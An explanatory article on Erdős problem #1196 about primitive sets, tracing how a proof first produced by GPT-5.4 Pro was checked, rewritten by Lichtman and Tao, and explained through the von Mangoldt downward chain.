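# How GPT-5.4 Pro's output on Erdős problem #1196 became an accepted proof

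## What did problem #1196 ask, and what did GPT-5.4 Pro return?

Erdős problem #1196 is a number theory question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in the 1960s. They asked how large a certain sum over such a set can be when every number in the set is large, and conjectured that the maximum approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. The question stayed open until 13 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, returned a correct proof to Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. The number 1196 comes from the Erdős Problems website, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues Erdős's problems.

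### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

Mathematicians call a set of whole numbers greater than 1 *primitive* if no member divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {2, 3, 6} is not, because 2 divides 6. The primes form a primitive set, as do the whole numbers from 1,001 to 2,000, since even twice the smallest is 2,002. The idea dates from the 1930s, when Erdős used primitive sets to give an elementary proof that the abundant numbers (those smaller than the sum of their proper divisors) make up a definite, positive share of all whole numbers. People then began to study the sets for their own sake.

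Many primitive sets are infinite, so counting members is a poor way to compare them. Erdős gave each number n the weight 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm. The *Erdős sum* of a set A, written f(A), is the total weight of its members. For {6, 10, 15} it is 0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025, or about 0.161. For {2, 3} it is larger, about 1.025.

With the weight 1/n, some primitive sets, such as the primes, have an infinite sum. With 1/(n log n), the sum over *all* whole numbers from 2 up is still infinite, but it grows very slowly, reaching only about 6.2 by 10^100. Erdős proved in 1935 that, with this second weight, the sums over primitive sets all stay below one fixed bound.

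A few small numbers can contribute more to an Erdős sum than many large ones. The primes have an Erdős sum of about 1.6366, and 44 percent of it comes from the number 2. The Erdős sum of the thousand whole numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 is only about 0.096.

### The conjecture

Problem #1196 concerns what is still possible once small numbers are off limits. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the eight-author paper that later grew out of the proof, date the conjecture to 1966; Lichtman (2023), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, gives 1968. It reads:

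If A is a primitive set and every member of A is at least x, then f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1) as x grows.

The symbol o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as x grows, at an unspecified rate. So the conjecture is that for any positive margin, however small, once x is large enough, no primitive set whose elements are all at least x has an Erdős sum above 1 plus that margin.

The conjecture is about the worst case, where a different primitive set can be chosen for each x. If the set is fixed, the sum over its members that are at least x tends to zero as x grows, because the full sum is finite.

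The number 1 is roughly the total weight of all the whole numbers from x to x^e, where e is 2.718…. For x = 1,000, that range ends at roughly 143 million. The conjecture says that a primitive set of large numbers, however it is spread out towards infinity, has a total weight no greater than that of this whole range, apart from the vanishing error.

### Why the constant is 1

The obvious candidates for a large Erdős sum turn out to have small ones. The whole numbers between x and 2x have a sum of about 0.69/log x, and the primes above x have a sum of about 1/log x. Both tend to zero as x grows, which might suggest that the answer to the problem is 0.

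The sets that show otherwise consist of the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats. For k = 2 these are 4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on. Each such set is primitive, because a proper multiple of a number always has more prime factors than the number itself. And the smallest member is 2^k, so raising k pushes the whole set past any x. Lichtman (2019), in *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture*, computed the sums to twenty digits for k up to 10 and took the comparison with 1 as far as k = 20:

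| Prime factors (k) | Smallest member | Erdős sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6366 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1448 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.0308 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.9973 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.9888 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.9971 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.99999 |

The sums fall until k = 6 and then climb back towards 1. William Banks and Greg Martin had conjectured in 2013 that they would keep falling. Nobody could have found these values by adding terms one at a time, because numbers up to a trillion account for less than half of the sum for k = 4, and most of the sum for k = 6 comes from numbers with about 175 digits.

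Lichtman also proved that the sums tend to 1. A rough calculation shows why. The Sathe–Selberg theorem estimates how many numbers up to t have exactly k + 1 prime factors. In the range that matters, where log log t is close to k, the count is about (t/log t) · (log log t)^k / k!. Using this estimate in the Erdős sum and substituting y = log log t turns the sum into the integral of y^k e^(−y) from zero to infinity, divided by k!. The integral equals k!, so the result is 1. Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023) later showed in *On Erdős sums of almost primes* that the sum is 1 − (0.0656… + o(1)) k²/2^k.

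So there are primitive sets of numbers above x whose Erdős sums approach 1 as x grows, which means no constant smaller than 1 could be right. The upper bound remained to be proved.

### The earlier bounds

The first upper bound goes back to Erdős's 1935 paper. Alexeev and colleagues point out that his argument contains the bound, although he did not state it for sets of large numbers. For each member a of the set, the argument uses the multiples ab in which every prime factor of b is at least P(a), the largest prime factor of a. For a = 6, b can be any odd number, so the multiples are 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on, which make up one twelfth of all whole numbers.

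If the set is primitive, the collections belonging to two different members never overlap. When a number in a's collection is written as a product of primes in increasing order, the primes of a come first. If the primes of two members both came first in the same number, the shorter list would be the start of the longer one, so one member would divide the other. Since the collections don't overlap, their shares of the whole numbers add up to at most 1.

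A theorem of Franz Mertens about primes implies that the share of a is roughly 1/(e^γ a log P(a)), where γ = 0.5772… is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Since P(a) ≤ a, that share is at least about 1/(e^γ a log a), which is the weight of a in the Erdős sum divided by e^γ. Adding over all members gives f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1), where e^γ is about 1.781.

In *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (2018), Lichtman and Pomerance reworked this argument to prove that f(A) < e^γ for every primitive set, including those containing small numbers. Earlier upper bounds for all primitive sets were 2.886, 2.77 and 1.84.

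The 1935 argument loses precision by replacing log P(a) with log a, where P(a) is the largest prime factor of a. If P(a) is about the square root of a, the argument overestimates the weight of a by a factor of two. When P(a) is nearly as large as a, the overestimate is tiny, so there is almost nothing to improve. Lichtman showed that a primitive set cannot contain too many members of this second kind. If every member a is smaller than P(a)^(1+v), for some v between 0 and 1, then the collections take up at most about √v of the whole numbers instead of all of them. Combining this limit with the improvement for the other members gives the integral of 1/(2√v(1+v)) from 0 to 1, which equals π/4. This lowers the bound for large numbers to e^γπ/4, about 1.399.

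That was the record when Price typed in the problem, and it left a gap of 40 percent. A small repair seemed unlikely to close the gap, because the 1935 argument does not use the full strength of primitivity. It works equally well for a looser class of sets, in which one member may divide another as long as it does not stand at the front in the way just described. Lichtman proved that e^γ is essentially the best possible bound for that class, so any proof of the constant 1 had to use more of the divisibility structure than Erdős had.

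### A better-known neighbour, #164

The same 2023 paper settled a different question from #1196, the *Erdős primitive set conjecture*, which is #164 on the website. The conjecture is that among all primitive sets the primes have the largest Erdős sum, so f(A) never exceeds 1.6366…. Erdős asked about it in 1986. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved it in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis, and the journal version appeared in June 2023. That proof also relied on the factor π/4. Because 1.399 is less than 1.6366, members that are not prime cannot raise the sum above that of the primes, once explicit estimates have taken care of the small numbers.

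Problem #164 allows small numbers, and they determine the answer. For sets of large numbers, the theorem gives only an upper bound of 1.6366, which is weaker than the 1.399 from the same paper. However, Alexeev and colleagues remark that their bound for #1196 implies #164, by an argument Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang had used in 1993.

In his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the eight authors, ranks #1196 among the best-known open problems on primitive sets. Lichtman had tried to prove it but got stuck.

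### The run of 13 April 2026

Price knew none of this history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he entered the problem on an idle Monday afternoon, "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes". Late in 2025, he and Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, had started something of a craze by giving randomly chosen open problems from the website to a free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher then bought each of them a subscription to ChatGPT Pro, the paid tier that includes the stronger models.

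The proof came from a single prompt, which a commenter copied from the shared chat into the Hacker News discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt begins by telling the model not to search the internet. It then describes the task as a test of how well the model can craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", gives the subject as number theory and primitive sets, and asks for a full unconditional proof or disproof, meaning one that doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. The problem statement follows, and the last line repeats that the argument may need creative and novel elements.

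The prompt contains almost no mathematical help, with no suggested technique and no indication of whether the conjecture is true. The ban on searching is a limited safeguard because it covers only live web pages, and the model's training data may well have included the papers on the earlier bounds.

According to the chat, GPT-5.4 Pro reasoned for 80 minutes and 17 seconds before answering. It then took about 30 minutes more to write the proof up as a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. A later post in the discussion thread under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* dates the 80-minute proof to 13 April.

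What came back was stronger than the conjecture. By way of a random process that divides a number down step by step, the output proved that every primitive set A whose members are all at least x satisfies

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

The notation O(1/log x) means "at most some fixed constant times 1/log x", with the same constant for every set and every x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had asked only that the excess over 1 tend to 0 as x grows. This bound achieves that, closing the 40 percent gap, and also gives a rate. The rate is slow, since 1/log x is about 0.145 at a thousand, 0.072 at a million and 0.036 at a trillion, and halving it means squaring x. Because the notation leaves the constant unstated, the formula doesn't give a numerical limit at any particular x.

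Price could not confirm that any of the output was correct, so he sent it to Barreto. He told Scientific American that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution".

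## Why did a correct proof need experts to make sense of it?

When GPT-5.4 Pro finished its run, nobody knew that the proof was correct. Language models often write convincing mathematics that contains mistakes, so someone who knew the subject had to read the proof. The way the model wrote its argument made this harder than necessary.

### From Price to the experts

The link to the chat in Alexeev and colleagues' paper contains a timestamp of 16:40 UTC on 13 April. Price could not check the proof himself. In such cases, he gives a proposed solution to a fresh chat, asks the model to check it, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes Barreto working the same way. But language models miss many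 errors and report others that don't exist, as Castelvecchi points out, so passing a second chat's check is weak evidence that a proof is right.

Barreto could go further than Price in assessing the model's output. When he reviewed the message, he realized that he and Price had something special and alerted experts, Scientific American reports. He explained on the Erdős Problems forum that, in his view, the model had taken a creative step that people had overlooked despite years of work. It had used a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current state. Barreto, a second-year undergraduate, could judge whether this idea was new without being able to vouch for every line of the proof. He also had a stake in the outcome, since he had said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, as The Decoder noted at the time.

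Lichtman was the obvious person to ask because he held the record bound of 1.399 and had worked on the problem for seven years. According to the BBC radio programme More or Less, he woke up to an email claiming a solution. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes his post on X: "I would say this is a Book Proof of the result." The phrase comes from Erdős, who liked to imagine a book in which God had written the most elegant proof of every theorem.

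Price posted the solution on the Erdős Problems website, and by 15 April Smith's AI-written item, *GPT-5.4 Pro Solves 60-Year-Old Erdős Problem #1196, Finds 'Book Proof'*, had Lichtman's phrase in its headline. So the first public post and the first expert judgement that the argument held both came within about two days of the run. Tao also joined the forum discussion early. While the computer check of the proof was still in progress, he wrote that the work would be a "meaningful contribution to the anatomy of integers", the study of how whole numbers break up into primes, and that its value went well beyond this one problem.

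### Why an expert might not have looked

Two days is fast for a proof from a stranger with no mathematical training. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who can't verify an AI's output usually ask it to generate a proof, check the proof, and then write the paper. He said the resulting papers are often 100 to 200 pages long, and that no human has read them or is going to.

Price's submission looked much the same. He could not verify the proof, and the model had also written the LaTeX version. An expert who received it would have had to decide whether to spend hours checking a proof that the model had produced in less than two hours. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce text that looks pretty convincing, and that finding out whether it contains a mistake takes a lot of time. Journals already struggle to find enough referees for papers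 that people write.

Price and Barreto had also made a mistaken claim before. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Erdős problem #333 and said that, as far as the two of them knew, it was the first time a language model had fully resolved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and added that he had now fallen for this twice. The trouble that time was novelty, and even a correct proof can waste an expert's time if the result is already known.

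They did better in January 2026 with problem #728, about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify that the new proof's logic was valid. So by April, a message from Barreto carried more weight than one from an unknown user.

It also helped that the problem interested mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who is critical of the hype around AI mathematics, called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the preceding months. Lichtman was far more interested, and he already knew the background.

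He could probably also rule out the most likely kind of wrong proof quickly. He knew from his own work that the 1935 argument could not get down to 1 on its own, so if the model had just repackaged it, he would have known the proof was wrong before he found the mistake. But the output started differently. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with "kind of a standard sequence of moves", and the model had skipped them.

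Length probably mattered too. In May 2026, Castelvecchi put the limit for AI-produced proofs at three or four pages, and somewhat higher for Google's internal models. If that was right, a 150-page AI paper was very unlikely to be correct, but a short argument for a famous conjecture was worth at least a look.

This arrangement is informal. Price depends on Barreto to find mathematicians who know enough to judge a proof and are willing to read it, and most of the people Bloom describes have no one to do this for them. A correct proof from one of them could easily go unread among the wrong ones.

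### What was wrong with the text

Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to "sift through and actually understand what it was trying to say". His praise on X suggests something more polished, but the two remarks are compatible if "Book Proof" describes the argument and "poor" describes the writing. That seems the most natural reading, and it means the argument's elegance became visible only after someone had worked through the output.

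"Poor" could refer to several different problems, and the worst would be a false step. The proof uses a random process that moves from a number n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. Since q can be 4 or 9 as well as a prime, the process can jump from 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 straight to 3. An argument that assumed the process always removes one prime factor at a time would be wrong, and editing the text would not fix it.

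A missing step is less serious. The proof needs an estimate for the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over large prime powers q. If the model had stated this estimate without deriving it, the theorem would still be true, but a careful reader would have to do the calculation before believing the proof.

A reader may also be unable to tell which step of a proof matters, even when every step is present and true. People reported this defect in the #1196 proof. According to a post on Bloom's website, in an exchange with Tao about the model's reasoning, AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to "dwell at length on rather routine components of an argument" without stressing the original part.

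The new idea is the choice of process, which fits on one line. Estimating the sum takes about half a page when written out in full, but it is a standard exercise in partial summation (the version of integration by parts that works for sums). If a proof is written with equal emphasis on every line, most of its length goes to steps a number theorist could do unaided, and nothing marks the one line they had never seen before. One contributor to the forum used a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to help reverse-engineer the proof.

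No source documents a more serious defect in the raw output, such as a false step or a gap that somebody had to repair. Lichtman's complaint is that the text was hard to understand. The paper also suggests that the proof needed no repair. Alexeev and colleagues write that an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the initial proof for #1196, and they list no human contributions to it like those they list elsewhere. For their new proof of the neighbouring problem #164, for example, they list the random process and the suggestion of two lemmas as the main human contributions.

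That is good evidence that the model's argument was essentially complete, but it doesn't show that every line was correct. The same authors say that people generated and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI's versions as starting points where appropriate, and mathematicians often fill small gaps without mentioning it. The later computer check covers a rewritten version of the argument, so it can't show whether every line of the original was correct either.

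### The first rewrite

By late April, Lichtman and Tao had shortened the proof so that, in the words of Scientific American, it "better distills the LLM's key insight". Physics World says the model's approach led to a correct proof in less than a page, which probably describes Lichtman and Tao's version better than the text Lichtman had to sift through.

An expert had already accepted the argument before it was rewritten, but most mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true. "The goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena," Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Castelvecchi, and he does not want AI systems that merely announce that a theorem is true. People who work with these models also routinely rewrite the models' proofs. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to the Erdős Problems forum, says that the ideas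 in many of his recent papers came from AI, but that the proofs he writes are "simpler, more general, and easier to read" than ChatGPT's.

After the rewriting, the main argument for #1196 takes little more than a page in the eight-author paper from May. Alexeev and colleagues moved the partial summation into an earlier section of preliminary estimates, where a specialist can skip it. They gave the random process more prominence, naming it the von Mangoldt downward chain and stating that it is fundamental to what follows.

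They also compared it with an older process, which they call the Mertens chain, that always divides a number by its largest prime factor. They found this chain implicit in much of the earlier work, going back to 1935, though nobody had described that work in quite those terms. From the comparison, a specialist can quickly see that the new process can remove any prime factor, not just the largest, with odds that depend on the prime.

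The link to probability theory also became explicit in the paper. According to Tao, the model's solution established that link only implicitly, so a reader had to notice it. The paper is organized around the link and has the word "chains" in its title.

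## How does the cleaned-up proof work?

The proof that Alexeev and colleagues published in May needs little beyond undergraduate number theory and probability. It uses *divisibility chains*, which are sequences of whole numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such chain, because the smaller of any two would divide the larger. The proof builds random chains that pass through every large number often enough for this fact to limit the Erdős sum.

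### Counting with random chains

The proof uses a random divisibility chain, which contains each n with some probability h(n). The sum of h(n) over a primitive set A is the average number of members of A in the chain. No chain contains more than one, so the sum is at most 1. If h(n) is at least 1/(n log n) for every n, then the Erdős sum f(A) is also at most 1.

The divisors of 210 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 are a small example. A chain starts at 210 and removes the four primes in a random order, which might give 210, 30, 6, 2, 1. It passes through exactly one of the six divisors with two prime factors (6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35), each with probability 1/6. It passes through each divisor with one or three prime factors with probability 1/4, and always passes through 210 and 1. Every divisor therefore has probability at least 1/6, so a primitive set of divisors of 210 has at most six members. The six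 divisors with two prime factors reach that limit.

David Lubell published an argument of this kind in 1966, and Alexeev and colleagues regard their arguments as generalizations of it. The method is appealing because one suitable random chain gives a bound for all primitive sets, so nobody has to examine the infinitely many sets individually.

In his blog post, Tao explains that the method can in principle prove any true upper bound on the Erdős sums of primitive sets of numbers above x. If M is such a bound, then a total mass of M can be distributed over divisibility chains so that, for every n above x, the chains through n carry at least 1/(n log n) between them. So if the conjecture was true, suitable chains had to exist. But the proof of this uses linear programming duality, which shows that the chains exist without giving a usable description of them, so they still had to be found.

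### The von Mangoldt chain

The new proof uses a chain that starts at a large number and moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n until it reaches 1. Here Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p (including p itself), and 0 otherwise.

For n = 12, there are three possible moves:

| Divide by | Λ | Probability | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 | 0.279 | 6 |
| 4 | log 2 | 0.279 | 3 |
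| 3 | log 3 | 0.442 | 4 |

The divisors 6 and 12 are not prime powers, so the chain never divides by them. The three probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

The same holds for every n. If p^a is the highest power of p that divides n, then p, p², …, p^a each contribute log p, for a total of a · log p. Adding these totals over all the primes that divide n gives log n. The identity is the factorization of n into primes, written with logarithms. It is probably the formula that Scientific American describes as well known in related parts of mathematics, though nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question.

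From 12, the chain can reach 1 along five different paths:

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | 0.108 |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | 0.171 |
| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 4, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 3, 1 | 0.279 |

The set {4, 6} is primitive, and each of the first four paths meets it exactly once. The last path skips it, going directly from 12 to 3. Such skips leave some of the probability unused, so the bound is a little weaker than it might have been, but still valid.

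The chain is more likely to divide by a large prime than by a small one. From 202 = 2 · 101, it divides by 101 with probability 0.87 and by 2 with probability 0.13. The proof depends on the chain nearly preserving the weight 1/(n log n). A contributor to the discussion on Bloom's website points out that a simpler rule, which gives both primes the same chance, does not come close to preserving it.

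### From the chain to the bound

Let A be a primitive set whose members are all at least x. The first step is to fix a larger number X and ignore the members of A above it, so that the chains have a highest possible starting point. The final bound does not depend on X, so it also holds for f(A), which is the limit of the sums up to X as X grows.

A chain that starts at 12 can only reach divisors of 12, so no single starting number will do. Alexeev and colleagues put some mass b(n) on every n from x to X and let all of it run down the chain. At each step, the mass at n splits among the numbers n/q in the proportions Λ(q)/log n. From here on, h(n) stands for the total mass that ever passes through n. Mass can start at n or arrive from a multiple nq, so

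h(n) = b(n) + Σ h(nq) · Λ(q)/log(nq),

where the sum runs over all q from 2 up.

The aim is to have h(n) equal to 1/(n log n) for every n from x to X. Putting this into the equation leaves only one choice for the starting mass:

b(n) = 1/(n log n) − Σ Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)),

where q now runs from 2 to X/n, because nothing starts above X. In words, the mass that starts at n is whatever part of its target does not arrive from above. If n is greater than X/2, it has no multiples in the range, so all of its mass starts there. Working down from X one number at a time then shows that exactly 1/(n log n) passes through every n.

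For example, when x = 5 and X = 12, only 5 and 6 have larger multiples in the range, 10 and 12 respectively. The target for 10 is 0.0434, and a share of log 2/log 10, or 30.1 percent, moves from there to 5. This supplies 0.0131 of the 0.1243 target for 5, so the remaining 0.1112 has to start at 5. Similarly, 12 supplies 0.0094 of the 0.0930 target for 6, and the other 0.0837 starts at 6. The other six numbers start with their full targets. The total starting mass is 0.494.

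#### The starting mass is never negative

The formula for b(n) contains a subtraction. If more than 1/(n log n) arrived at some n from above, b(n) would be negative and the counting argument would break down. So the proof needs the inequality

Σ Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)) ≤ 1/(n log n)

for every n in the range, even when the sum runs over all q from 2 up. A weight with this property is *sub-invariant*: if every number carries its weight and the chain takes one step, no number receives more than its own weight. (The forum discussion later produced a similar weight for which the two sides are exactly equal.)

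The left side contains log²(nq), which mixes n and q together. To separate them, Alexeev and colleagues use the identity 1/log² a = ∫ u a^(−u) du, with u running from zero to infinity. Taking a = nq and multiplying both sides of the inequality by n turns the left side into

∫ u n^(−u) · [Σ Λ(q)/q^(1+u)] du.

The sum in square brackets does not depend on n. It equals −ζ′(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and is at most 1/u. Replacing it with 1/u cancels the u in front and leaves the integral of n^(−u), which is 1/log n, the bound needed for the inequality.

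The bound 1/u itself comes from the alternating series

η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + …

For s above 1, η(s) increases with s. Since η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s), taking logarithms and differentiating shows that the sum in brackets is at most log 2/(2^u − 1), which is at most 1/u. Tao's blog post includes a short proof that η increases. In that proof, η(s) is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−X)), where X is a random positive number with a gamma distribution of shape s. Raising s has the same effect as adding another independent positive random number to X, which increases the average.

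The sharper bound, with log 2/(2^u − 1), shows that n receives at most a fraction log n/(log n + ½ log 2) of its weight from above. At n = 1,000 that is 95.2 percent. The inequality is therefore strict at every n, although the margin shrinks as n grows.

#### The one place where primitivity matters

The chain and the starting mass depend only on x and X, not on the set A. The next step is the first to use A, and the only one that needs A to be primitive.

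Each bit of mass runs down a divisibility chain, so it passes through at most one member of A. The members of A together therefore receive no more mass than started:

f(A) = Σ h(a) ≤ Σ b(n),

where a runs over the members of A up to X, and n runs over all whole numbers from x to X. (Strictly, the left side is the Erdős sum of the part of A up to X.) If A were allowed to contain divisibility chains of up to three members, a bit of mass could pass through three of them, and the bound would be three times as large.

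In the example from 5 to 12, the inequality implies that no primitive set in the range has an Erdős sum above 0.494. The true maximum is 0.439, attained by {5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11}.

#### Adding up the mass

The last task is to calculate how much mass starts in total. Summing the formula for b(n) directly gives a difference between two large sums, so it's easier to track where the mass ends up. Every step makes the number smaller, so all of the mass eventually drops below x. The total starting mass therefore equals the mass that crosses from x or above to below x.

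In the small example, mass stays in the range on only two moves, from 10 to 5 and from 12 to 6. All other moves take it below 5, and the amounts that cross add up to 0.494 again.

In general, a mass of 1/(r log r) passes through r, and a share Λ(q)/log r of it moves to r/q. The total crossing is therefore

Σ Λ(q)/(r log² r),

taken over all pairs where r lies between x and X, q divides r, and r/q is less than x. The paper gets to this expression by algebra. It uses the identity for Λ to write 1/(r log r) as a sum of the terms Λ(q)/(r log² r) over all divisors q of r, and the subtraction in b(n) then removes those with r/q at least x.

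Now group the crossings by the number n = r/q where the mass lands. Since r = nq is at least x, q has to be at least x/n. Dropping the condition that r is at most X only adds positive terms, so the total is no more than

Σ (1/n) · [Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq))],

with n running over the whole numbers below x, and q over those that are at least x/n and at least 2.

Mertens proved that the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to t is log t + O(1), so the two differ by a bounded amount however large t is. At t = 10, for example, the sum is 1.69 and log 10 is 2.30. Since log t is the integral of 1/t, a sum that contains Λ(q)/q should be close to the integral with dt/t in its place. The other factor in the sum here, 1/log²(nq), decreases as q grows, so partial summation bounds the error by a constant times that factor's value at the start of the sum.

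The sum in brackets is therefore close to the integral of 1/(t log²(nt)) from x/n to infinity. An antiderivative is −1/log(nt), so the integral is 1/log(n · x/n), or 1/log x. The n has cancelled. The error is O(1/log² x), again whatever n is. (If n is more than half of x, the sum starts at q = 2 instead of x/n, which makes the main term slightly smaller.)

So each n below x receives at most about 1/(n log x), and the sum of 1/n over these numbers is log x + O(1). The total is at most

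(log x + O(1)) · (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

f(A) is at most the total, so f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x), the bound in the model's output. The Erdős sums of the products of k primes approach 1 as k grows, so no choice of chain could give a constant below 1.

By the same estimates, the starting mass b(n) is about 1/(n log X), apart from the error terms. When X is much larger than x, the process is therefore close to picking a number between x and X with probability proportional to 1/n, then repeatedly dividing it by randomly chosen factors until it falls below x. The process passes through each n in that range with probability roughly 1/(n log n), regardless of how n factors.

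### Why the Mertens chain gives 1.781

The Mertens chain, which is implicit in Erdős's 1935 argument, always removes the largest prime factor, so from 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. If the chain starts at a random, very large whole number N, it passes through a number a exactly when N is one of the multiples that Erdős collected for a. He observed that these collections never overlap for different members of a primitive set, which is equivalent to saying that the set contains at most one number from each Mertens chain.

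With the Mertens chain in place of the von Mangoldt chain, the new proof would sometimes need a negative starting mass. Suppose every n has mass equal to its weight, 1/(n log n), and the Mertens chain takes one step. The number 7 receives mass only from 49, 77, 91 and the other products 7p with p at least 7, for a total of about 0.66 times its weight. The number 8 receives mass from 8p for every prime p, starting with 16, 24 and 40, for a total of about 1.39 times its weight. The starting mass b(8) would therefore have to be negative once X was large enough. With the von Mangoldt chain, 7 and 8 each receive at most 0.86 times their weight.

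The number 8 is a problem because its largest prime factor is small, so many of its multiples lead to it. Tao says that repeatedly dividing by the largest prime factor tends to select numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected.

The Mertens chain does have a weight that it preserves exactly:

(e^γ/n) · Π (1 − 1/p),

where the product runs over the primes p less than P(n), the largest prime factor of n. The numbers that move to n are the products np with p at least P(n). In the weight of np, the factor 1/p times the product over primes below p is the difference between two products, one over the primes below p and one over the primes up to and including p. When these differences are added together, everything cancels except the first product, which is the one in the weight of n.

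This weight is close to 1/(n log P(n)) when P(n) is large, by another of Mertens's theorems. The proof requires 1/(n log n). The two agree when n is prime, but the Mertens weight is much larger than required when P(n) is much smaller than n.

The factor e^γ in front is the cost. Without it, the weight is exactly the probability that a Mertens chain from a random large number passes through n. This probability is about 0.561/(n log P(n)), since 1/e^γ is about 0.561. The following table compares the two chains for large n, as multiples of the required 1/(n log n):

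| Largest prime factor of n | Mertens chain | von Mangoldt chain |
|---|---|---|
| n itself (n is prime) | 0.56 | about 1 |
| about n^(1/2) | 1.12 | about 1 |
| about n^(1/10) | 5.61 | about 1 |

The Mertens chain passes through primes, and through numbers such as 2p where p is a large prime, only a little more than half as often as the proof requires. The only way to correct this is to multiply all the mass by e^γ ≈ 1.781, which raises the bound by the same factor. Alexeev and colleagues confirm that using the Mertens chain and its weight in their argument recovers f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1), the bound implicit in Erdős's paper.

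A primitive set can consist mostly of numbers that the Mertens chain passes through too rarely, so it doesn't help that the chain passes through numbers often enough on average. The mean of log n/log P(n) over large whole numbers is e^γ, which exactly offsets the factor of 0.561.

The von Mangoldt chain avoids this bias because the mass arriving at n is (1/n) · Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)), which depends on the size of n but not on its prime factors. A contributor to the thread on Bloom's website identifies this as the key feature of the method. This is also why the chain sometimes divides by 4 or 9. If it could remove only one prime at a time, and each prime kept the same overall share of the probability, it would divide n by p with probability a log p/log n, where p^a is the highest power of p dividing n. Such exponents would then appear in the formula for the arriving mass, making it depend on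 the factorization of n.

### The wrong turn "at move one"

No choice of starting mass would have made the Mertens chain work. For example, the set {3, 6} is not primitive, but the Mertens chain goes from 6 to 2, so it never meets both 3 and 6, and the argument treats the set as if it were primitive. Any bound that relies only on Mertens chains therefore also holds for Lichtman's looser class of sets, for which no constant below e^γ is possible. The von Mangoldt chain can meet both 3 and 6, because it moves from 6 to 3 with probability 0.387.

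Tao probably meant this when he told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In Lichtman's account of the standard argument, the first move is to replace 1/(a log a) with the larger 1/(a log P(a)). The move is correct and was all Erdős needed in 1935, but it ties the argument to the Mertens chain.

Tao first described the mistake on the forum by saying that the literature had begun by transferring the problem to a continuous setting, which was somewhat suboptimal. Another contributor objected that the arguments of Erdős and Lichtman seemed entirely discrete. If anything, they were too discrete, since they sorted whole numbers into separate collections when they should have worked with functions on the numbers, such as transition probabilities. Tao then rephrased his point to say that the earlier arguments had mainly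 tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the von Mangoldt methods require all of its prime factors.

Both descriptions fit the calculation for 12. The Mertens chain sends everything at 12 to 4, while the von Mangoldt chain splits it between 6, 4 and 3. The same contributor called the Mertens chain a deterministic approximation to the chain that led to a solution. The approximation is fairly good, because the von Mangoldt chain removes the largest prime factor at the first step about 62 percent of the time, averaged over large whole numbers. That may be why choosing the Mertens chain looked so harmless.

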